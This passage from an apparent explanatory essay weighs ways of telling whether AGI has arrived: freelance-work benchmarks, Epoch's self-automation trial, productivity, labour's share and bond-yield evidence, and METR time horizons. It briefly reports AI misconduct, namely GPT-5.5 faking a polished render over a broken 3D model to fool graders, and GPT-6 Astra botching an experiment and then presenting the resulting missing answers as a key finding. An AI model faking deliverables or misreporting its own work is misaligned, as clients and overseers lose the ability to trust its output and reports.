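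The Remote Labor Index, published at almost the same time, gave a much bleaker picture. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects, described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, came from freelancers on Upwork and include animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI receives the client's brief and files and must hand in a finished product. Human reviewers compare this with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

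The best system in the first round passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Reviewers attributed 46% of the failures to amateurish quality and 36% to missing pieces, such as a video that broke off early. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In October Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project.

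Some of this rise came from changes to the testing rather than from better models. The testers originally allowed $30 of computing per project. By July they allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had added a second AI agent that criticises each draft until it approves the draft or the budget runs out. Reviewers also rank the AI products against one another, and these rankings improved steadily while nearly every project was still failing. The rankings are more useful for early warning because they improved well before clients would have accepted the work.

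Agents' Last Exam, co-led by a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a program instead of human graders to check the AI's work against a hidden reference answer for each task. Tasks include laying out a circuit board, finding out why a payment service is failing, and calculating legal fees from a billing register. When the test came out in June 2026, it had more than 1,500 tasks, and every leading model scored 0% on the hardest tier, as The College Fix reported. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives November results for 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of them and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. These tasks are a different set from the hardest tier in June, so the results don't show how much the models improved.

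Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 of its tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch could leave the task to the model. In October the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

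Epoch published a new round of results in November, and again no model met the standard for employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two roughly tie on Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, so an employer who chose between them by the index would have missed a large difference. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so they would need a supervisor even if their work were good on average.

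Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and Epoch's staff were judging machines that might replace them. No model passed any task, but Epoch had already removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Why the scores disagree

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 65% in Epoch's trial, about 43% on Agents' Last Exam and 21% on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI had said in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model showed "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" on the most demanding professional work.

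The scores differ partly because the testers count different things. Epoch's 65% is the share of grading criteria that the work met, while the other two figures are shares of whole tasks. If we count whole tasks in Epoch's trial too, GPT-6 Astra's score falls to zero, from its best result of the three to its worst. Similarly, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on Agents' Last Exam rises from 45.9% to 77.4% with credit for partly finished work. Suppose that a report has 20 elements and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The average report is then 95% correct, but only 36% of reports have no mistakes (0.95 to the twentieth power).

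Performance also depends on how open-ended the task is. A program can grade a circuit board or a fee calculation because somebody has specified the result exactly. Epoch's tasks depend more on judgement, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered graph where a human designer drew a simple one. In most jobs, the worker also has to find out what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, so even its low scores come from work that somebody else had already defined.

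Experts can prefer one product to another without judging it good enough for a client to accept. They may prefer a model's work because its layout is neater, or because the human version is also flawed, even when the model's work is unusable. The Remote Labor Index also compares products, but its reviewers must decide whether the AI's version could go to a client as it stands.

Graders can also make mistakes. One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a redesigned bathroom, with a floor plan and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of the room. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human reviewers on older models. On GPT-5.5, which was not one of those models, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects, while people accepted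 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that their automated grader agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with one another. So real work is harder to fake than an exam only if the grader checks it as carefully as a paying client would, and that takes expensive human time.

The choice of tasks may be the largest source of disagreement. One Scale Labs page reports 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 on a set of software engineering tasks and about 21% for the best model on freelance projects. Half of the 122 tasks in Agents' Last Exam come from engineering, computing, mathematics and the natural sciences, and only two are legal, so the test does not resemble a cross-section of jobs. Agents' Last Exam and GDPval are still meant to cover a broad range of work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think that is a mistake, because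 they expect AI's early revenue to come from a few fields where the best models repay their high cost. Their test includes fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, and leaves out government and real estate. When the test launched in November, the best model scored 12%.

Kan and colleagues' approach is backwards as a test of whether AI is general, since a system that designs chips but can't run a lettings office is not general. But they have a point about early warning. Governments would want to know about AI that can break into networks or speed up its own development well before it can do most jobs, and a broad average would hide those abilities.

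### From tasks to jobs

All four trials test pieces of work, while Nilsson wanted to count jobs, and the two measures can give very different results. Two hypothetical economies each have 100 equal-sized jobs, and each job consists of ten equally important tasks. In the first, AI can do nine of the ten tasks in every job. In the second, it can do all ten tasks in 90 of the jobs and none in the rest. AI can do 90% of the tasks in both, but on Nilsson's measure the first economy scores 0% and the second 90%. Everyone in the first economy still has work, perhaps better paid because each person gets more done, while nine in ten people in the second face competition from AI for their whole job.

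Cotra would ask how much output would fall if the people left. Machines have long done most of the heavy work in farming, but all output would stop without people to run them. She calls the first point at which machines can keep a sector going on their own, however badly, "adequacy". In the first imaginary economy, AI falls short of adequacy everywhere if the missing task is essential to each job, so by this standard a system can take over nine-tenths of the work and still be a tool.

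It can be a very valuable tool, though. Suppose that a task takes an expert *T* hours, that checking an AI's attempt takes *r* hours, and that the attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If the expert starts again after each failure, the expected time is

*r* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

which beats doing the task unaided whenever *r* is less than *p* × *T*. With an eight-hour task, a one-hour check and even odds of success, the average falls to five hours. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed such savings for GDPval and considered how models under human oversight could make the work cheaper and faster. On the Remote Labor Index, a 21% success rate and a median project of 11.5 hours leave about 2.4 hours for checking before the AI wastes more of the expert's time than it saves. Businesses can therefore have good reason to buy AI that fails most of the time, and heavy use is weak evidence that AI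 can do whole jobs.

Jobs also change once AI enters them. When Epoch handed its basic charts to AI, its staff kept the harder parts of the work, so a trial built from their tasks next year will contain more of those. Similarly, most workers in 1800 farmed, and machines now do most of what they did by hand, but that doesn't mean machines do most of today's work, because people moved into other jobs. AI may never score 100% on an employment test that always uses the current list of jobs, since the list drops whatever machines have mastered. If the list is fixed at, say, 2020, AI can pass the test, but by then the list may describe jobs that few people still have. A fixed list is better for detecting AGI, because new kinds of work can't lower the score.

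Being able to do a job is also different from being hired for it. A hospital may need a licensed pharmacist's signature even if a machine makes fewer mistakes, and some patients will want to hear bad news from a person. The survey definition of high-level machine intelligence therefore excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Tern, too, could do jobs it wasn't hired for during the two years before it went on sale. Being hired can also make a machine seem more capable than it is. A company might replace its telephone staff with a system that handles complaints worse, because the system is cheap and the customers have nowhere else to go.

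## The view that the economy as a whole shows it

A company that replaces its telephone staff with a cheaper but worse machine adds little to its country's output, even if the change looks striking. Some economists therefore judge by the whole economy rather than individual jobs, and would accept that AGI has arrived only when growth, wages or employment depart from past trends.

People who hold this view have good reasons to rely on economic statistics. Government statisticians calculate output, pay and productivity (output per hour worked) from surveys and business records, and AI companies have no say in the methods. A company can train a model on puzzles that resemble a test, or report only the best of twelve scores, but neither raises national output. The statistics also cover things most people care about, such as what their pay will buy and whether they can find work. And nobody has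 to decide beforehand which abilities matter, because output will rise only modestly while the tasks that AI can't do slow down the rest.

### How much growth would count

Economists who take this view usually look for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) note in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that such a system need not match every human ability. A machine could therefore be transformative without being AGI. A machine that matches people at everything might also change very little if it costs far more than they do.

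The usual measure is a tenfold rise in the growth rate, roughly what the industrial revolution brought. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, so Chow and colleagues set the threshold at 30%. At that rate, output would double in less than three years instead of about 23.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes Ajeya Cotra's version, which adds a condition. The software must cause a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, assuming people use it everywhere it would be profitable. This defines the software by what it could do, so a system could meet the definition before statisticians found any effect.

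A threshold alone doesn't show how abruptly growth rises. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a test for a gradual takeoff, where "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The takeoff is gradual if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Output that doubles in *n* years grows at a yearly rate of

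2^(1/*n*) − 1

which is about 19% for four years and 100% for one year.

Suppose the economy grows by 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years and then by 100%. Output has already multiplied by about 2.1 before the explosive year, so this takeoff is gradual. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 5% and 10% before the 100% year, output has risen by only 23% beforehand, and the takeoff is fast. Readers of the national accounts would get several years' notice in the first case and hardly any in the second. Kokotajlo thinks people could lose most of their influence over AI before growth changes at all.

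### Signs that might come before the boom

Growth of 19% a year would be obvious to everyone, so signs that appear while growth is still normal are more useful. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for such signs in 2021. He asked whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity", a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI accelerate one another and growth rises rapidly.

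A simple model explains what he was looking for. In today's economy, as Korinek (2024) describes it in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = *A* · *F*(*K*, *L*)

Labour grows slowly, so it limits output no matter how much equipment companies buy. If machines *M* can do everything that workers do, the equation becomes

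*Y* = *A* · *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

Companies can build as much *M* as they like, which removes the limit. People then supply a shrinking part of *L* + *M*, and their share of income shrinks with it.

Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy is heading that way. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now follows three of them in its Transformation Tracker.

| Nordhaus's sign | Does Stanford track it? |
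|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | No. Estimates are hard to keep up to date and to interpret |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | No. The ratio could rise at first and fall later |
| Computers and software make up more of the capital | Yes |
| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | Not yet, for lack of regular estimates |

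The first sign is that capital and labour are gross substitutes, which means that if machines become 10% cheaper, for example, companies buy so many more that machines take up a larger share of their spending. The fourth sign is ambiguous because companies may install many computers long before the computers do much work, and because each computer would produce more once automation was extensive.

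Before ChatGPT was released, Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near." The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* currently finds no decisive evidence of transformation. In July 2026 it rated six of its twelve series as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The neutral series included growth in output and in productivity, and the mild ones were real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of investment in computers and software.

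One of the lab's additions measures how much of the money spent on a product goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot sells for $100, of which the factory pays $30 in wages, keeps $30 as a return on its equipment and spends $40 on parts. If the parts maker splits its $40 equally between wages and capital, capital's share is $50, or 50%. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human labor. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, which is some evidence against a self-expanding machine economy.

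The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, are less alarming than they sound. For each series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and then simulates how the series would have varied if it had stayed at the trend's 2010 level. It calls a reading strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th percentile of these simulations, and mild if it is between the 80th and the 95th. A series that keeps climbing at its old pace can therefore earn a strong rating, and the lab's notes describe both of these as continuing their historical upward trends. The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, but a trend that has persisted since before 2010 can't show that anything new has happened. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve series would earn at least a mild rating.

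### Productivity, young workers and labour's share

In newer figures, American productivity growth has sped up, but only to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2% a year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December, output per hour in businesses outside farming has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and by 2.4% over the full year.

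The first estimate for the same quarter, published a month earlier, was 3.6%. For manufacturing, the bureau revised a rise of 0.3% to a fall of 0.5%. Anyone who reacts to a single quarter's figure may be misled by an error that statisticians are about to correct.

The cause is also in dispute. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) that the gains so far predate AI. The timing partly supports him, since the faster period starts three years before ChatGPT's release.

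Yet Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026), in *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, review trials in which AI assistants cut the time for writing, preparing documents and programming by roughly 30 to 60%. They call the contrast with national figures the "productivity paradox of AI". Simple arithmetic explains part of this contrast. If AI saves 30% of the time on tasks that take up a tenth of all working hours, it saves 3% of total hours. Spread over five years, that adds about 0.6 points to yearly productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

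Reorganisation can hide the gains for longer. A company that adopts AI pays people to redesign its procedures and retrain staff. Their hours count as work, but the new procedures don't count as output, so measured productivity stagnates or falls before it rises. Economists call this path the productivity J-curve, and Brault and colleagues cite a study of American manufacturers that found it among firms adopting AI. The gains from electricity took about 40 years to appear in factories. Statisticians may also miss gains. They later made large upward revisions to their early estimates of productivity growth for the computer boom of the 1990s.

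The labour market offers a more specific signal. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. A gap of this size would appear if, for example, the less exposed jobs grew by 10% while the exposed ones shrank by 11%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The paper's first version was published in August 2025, and the gap has widened steadily since.

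Later monthly figures from the same project fit this pattern. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a yearly fall. Across all ages, employment rose by 0.1% in exposed jobs and by 1.1% in the least exposed.

It is less clear that AI is responsible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work had changed who competes for office jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that the pattern remains when researchers control for interest rates and remote work or leave out the technology industry, so none of these explains it alone. The investor Marc Andreessen objects that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. He has an interest in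 the matter, but the timing gives his objection some support, since the decline began in 2023, when models made far more mistakes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* presents its facts as early, descriptive indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in a government household survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates, either by itself or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because graduates' unemployment is always about two percentage points higher in those months. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result.

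The two results can both be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a waiter is missing from the payroll count of programmers but is not unemployed. In that case a change in hiring would show up early in the payroll data but not in the unemployment rate. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would be weak evidence of AGI, because a system well short of AGI could handle the simple bug fixes and routine letters that companies used to give to beginners.

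Labour's share of income has moved furthest, falling to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7% while output per hour rose 2.4%, so a smaller part of the output went to workers. On a broader measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of all American income in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

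The model with *L* + *M* predicts this fall, but most of it came before large language models existed. The official share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) and mostly between 54% and 57% by the 2010s (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists the explanations economists disagree about: weaker bargaining power, automation, and changes in how business income is recorded. Changes in recording can lower the share without any change in the work, for example when the owner of a small firm takes profits instead of a salary. The share has dropped by a full point since the first quarter of 2026, much faster than its long-run decline. That deserves attention, but two quarters are too few to establish a new trend.

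### How long a change takes to stand out

An illustrative calculation shows how many years might be enough. Suppose that an economy grows by 2% a year on average, that its yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that each year's luck is independent of the last. Growth then rises for good by *d* points. After *n* years at the new rate, the average over those years has a standard error of 2/√*n* points. The rise stands out at two standard errors when *d* is at least 4/√*n*, so the wait is

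*n* = (4/*d*)²

A lasting rise in economic growth from 2% to 4% takes four years to stand out, and a rise to 3% takes sixteen. A rise to 10% stands out in the first year, when growth is already four standard errors above the old average.

The four-year figure is optimistic because it assumes that the observer knows when the change began and that growth in those four years is neither lucky nor unlucky. Half the time, bad luck will keep the average below the line. The observer needs nine years to have about an 84% chance of seeing the rise to 4%. Recessions and booms also last longer than a year, so each new year adds less information than the formula assumes.

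This makes economic growth a good way to detect an explosion but not a gradual build-up. If AGI raised growth to 30% a year, economists could tell from the statistics almost at once. But a system that could do most jobs might at first add only a percentage point or two to growth while companies worked out how to use it, and economists could spend most of a decade arguing over whether anything had changed.

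### What investors expect

Interest rates might move sooner, because they depend partly on what people expect. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in fifteen years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to save either. If enough people hold either view, borrowers must offer more to attract savings, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises. Chow and colleagues concluded that long-term real rates are a promising way to forecast transformative AI. They recommend using these rates rather than share prices, which fast growth could raise and fear of extinction would lower. Even fast growth may not raise share prices, since higher interest rates make a company's future profits worth less today.

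The simplest version of their argument is an equation known as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries were used to. Growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%. A 5% chance of extinction each year raises *ρ*, and therefore the real rate, by about 5 percentage points.

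Long-term interest rates would begin to rise before the boom. If investors were certain that growth would jump from 1% to 30% after seven years, the ten-year rate would be 10.7%, the average of seven years at 2% and three at 31%. But investors are never certain. If they gave that future a 10% chance, the ten-year rate would be about 2.6%, because the price of a ten-year bond would be a weighted average of its prices in the two futures. That is only 0.6 points above the normal 2%, and heavy government borrowing could cause a rise of the same size.

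History gives the theory some support. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. They admit that the data points overlap, so there is less independent evidence than there appears to be in the charts. Using inflation forecasts for 89 countries, they also found that real rates were higher where people expected faster growth. In an earlier version, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. By July 2026 the Stanford tracker rated the ten-year real rate as elevated, though not decisively outside its historical range.

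In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this more directly by examining US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, although they should have risen if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for AGI earlier. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, and when they controlled for other economic news.

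In a simple model like Chow and colleagues', the fall means that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome here is either extinction or an abundance so great that money hardly matters, which are grouped together because a bond would be worthless in both. It would be odd for investors to become less hopeful about growth whenever AI did better than expected, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which growth expectations rise. The gains may go to rich households, which save much of what they receive and put some of it into safe bonds. Or the people who buy government bonds may own few shares and expect AI to leave them poorer. Howard Kung, James Paron and a colleague, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also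 question whether the fall reflects pessimism about growth. In Kung's account, AI growth would bring in tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell which explanation is right. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. The bond market seems to react to AI, but nobody can yet say whether rising or falling yields would mean that AGI is near.

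The theory also has weak points. Uncertainty pushes rates down, because people save more when they fear ending up among the losers. People may also care mostly about how they compare with their neighbours, in which case a boom that lifts everyone gives nobody a reason to save less. New products could have a similar effect by giving people something worth saving for, however rich they become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there are different kinds of economic growth, and the effect on rates depends on which kind AI brings. In the models, only the link between extinction risk and high rates holds despite all these objections, and even then some people might keep saving for the futures in which they survive.

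Investors can also price in only what they know, so bond yields would not react to trial results that Tern's maker kept secret. If real rates did jump, a government would have to rule out its own borrowing as the cause before treating the jump as evidence about AI.

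## The view that autonomy and automated AI research show it first

Tern's maker kept its trial results secret while its researchers were using Tern in their work. Some people therefore expect the earliest good evidence of AGI to come from inside AI companies. They watch how much work AI can finish without help and how much of the work of building better AI it already does.

Proponents of this view focus on the abilities that would make AI dangerous or speed up its progress. A chatbot that only answers questions does harm mainly through people who act on its answers, and who can still change their minds. A system that works alone for a week could break into computer networks, or copy itself onto machines its owner doesn't control, before anybody checks what it has done. It could do this even if it were very bad at nursing and couldn't remember last month's conversations. AI that does AI research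 could also make every other ability arrive sooner, even if the only user were the laboratory that built it. Growth and employment figures could look normal while either of these things happened.

### Being able to work alone, and being allowed to

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. In practice, how independently a system works also depends on what people let it do. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI, have a separate scale for this independence. An AI is a tool if a person controls the task and hands over only routine steps, and a consultant if it does substantial work but only when asked. A collaborator shares the work equally with a person, an expert leads while a person guides it, and an agent works entirely alone.

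The role a company gives an AI system is an unreliable guide to what the system can do, because a cautious company may use a very capable system only as a consultant, and a careless one may let a poor system run unattended. To measure ability, testers have to give the system a task, leave it alone and see whether it succeeds.

### How to measure a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The AI usually finishes several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it runs for two hours.

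The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes 8 hours. Professionals averaging about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, or the researchers' estimate for the 21 tasks nobody had timed.

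Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, the probability of success is

*P* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

With natural logarithms, this is the same as

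*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The number *β* controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50% whatever *β* is. For an AI with a two-hour horizon and *β* = 1, the chance of success is 80% on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. In the real data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

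*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* examines a simpler idea, that an AI has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task lengthened by a fixed amount, the half-life. With a half-life of two hours, the 80% horizon would be 39 minutes, about a third of the 50% horizon, and success on an eight-hour task would be only 6%. The measured decline is more gradual, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

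An employer can't tell from the horizon what the AI can do reliably. On both curves above, a system with a two-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of less than two minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a single faulty task could distort the result.

### From two seconds to a working week

The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), or grew about 3.4-fold a year. Kwa and colleagues projected that it would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. They considered 2027 more likely if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

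They chose a month partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had proposed attaching a length of time to the term AGI. A "one-month AGI" outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the task. Ngo's definition covers all kinds of mental work, so a one-month horizon on software tasks alone would not meet it.

The faster trend continued. The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. METR first estimated that model's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, and later corrected a statistical mistake that affected its figures. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working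 week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of work in the spring of 2027, about two years ahead of the central projection from 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's horizon, and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models.

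### When the tasks run out

These recent estimates are much less certain than the early ones, because METR has few tasks long enough that the best models fail at them. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated how long the others take. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

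The formula predicts that a model with *β* = 1 and a horizon of 50 hours will succeed on 76% of 16-hour tasks, and that a model with the same *β* and a horizon of 100 hours will succeed on 86%. If both try 31 such tasks once, the first should complete about 24 and the second about 27. Luck alone will often change either result by two or three, so the test can hardly distinguish a model from one with twice the horizon.

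Some people then estimate the horizon indirectly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took the rise in a general capability index between Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, converted it into doublings of the horizon, and arrived at 87 hours. That figure assumes the old relationship between the index and the horizon still holds, but nobody had timed enough people on 87-hour tasks to check it.

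METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to evaluate the next model, Claude Mythos 5, in June, but still could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged that Mythos 5 could probably not "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks", but it relied partly on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic. METR therefore had to rely on judgement at the level of ability where the measure matters most.

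Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. To time people on a month-long task, testers have to pay several experts for a month each, some of whom will fail. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but still concludes that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

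Even a perfectly measured trend could mislead, because a constant doubling time can hide real progress speeding up or slowing down. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

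### Tidy tasks and messy ones

A program can score most of METR's tasks, and each comes with complete instructions, but real work is seldom so well defined. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they were improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, so messiness may delay the trend rather than stop it.

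Knowing the job also makes a large difference to how long a task takes. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A ten-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee between half an hour and two hours, so a one-week horizon is much less impressive when compared with the work of a company's own staff.

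The November update also tested judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of these tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the update's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

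The likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many times and gets a reward for success, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to a choice of research direction, which may take a year to prove good or bad. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and gave too much weight to the wrong information. The models in Epoch's trial similarly struggled to pick out the key findings. This seriously weakens the time horizon as a forecast of automated research, because this kind of judgement may be the last part left to people.

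### What share of the research AI does

The research that AI is already doing is more direct evidence, and OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

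By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Agents can spend many hours on something useless, so the company also estimates how often they succeed. An AI classifier uses records of the work to judge whether each task succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome is unclear.

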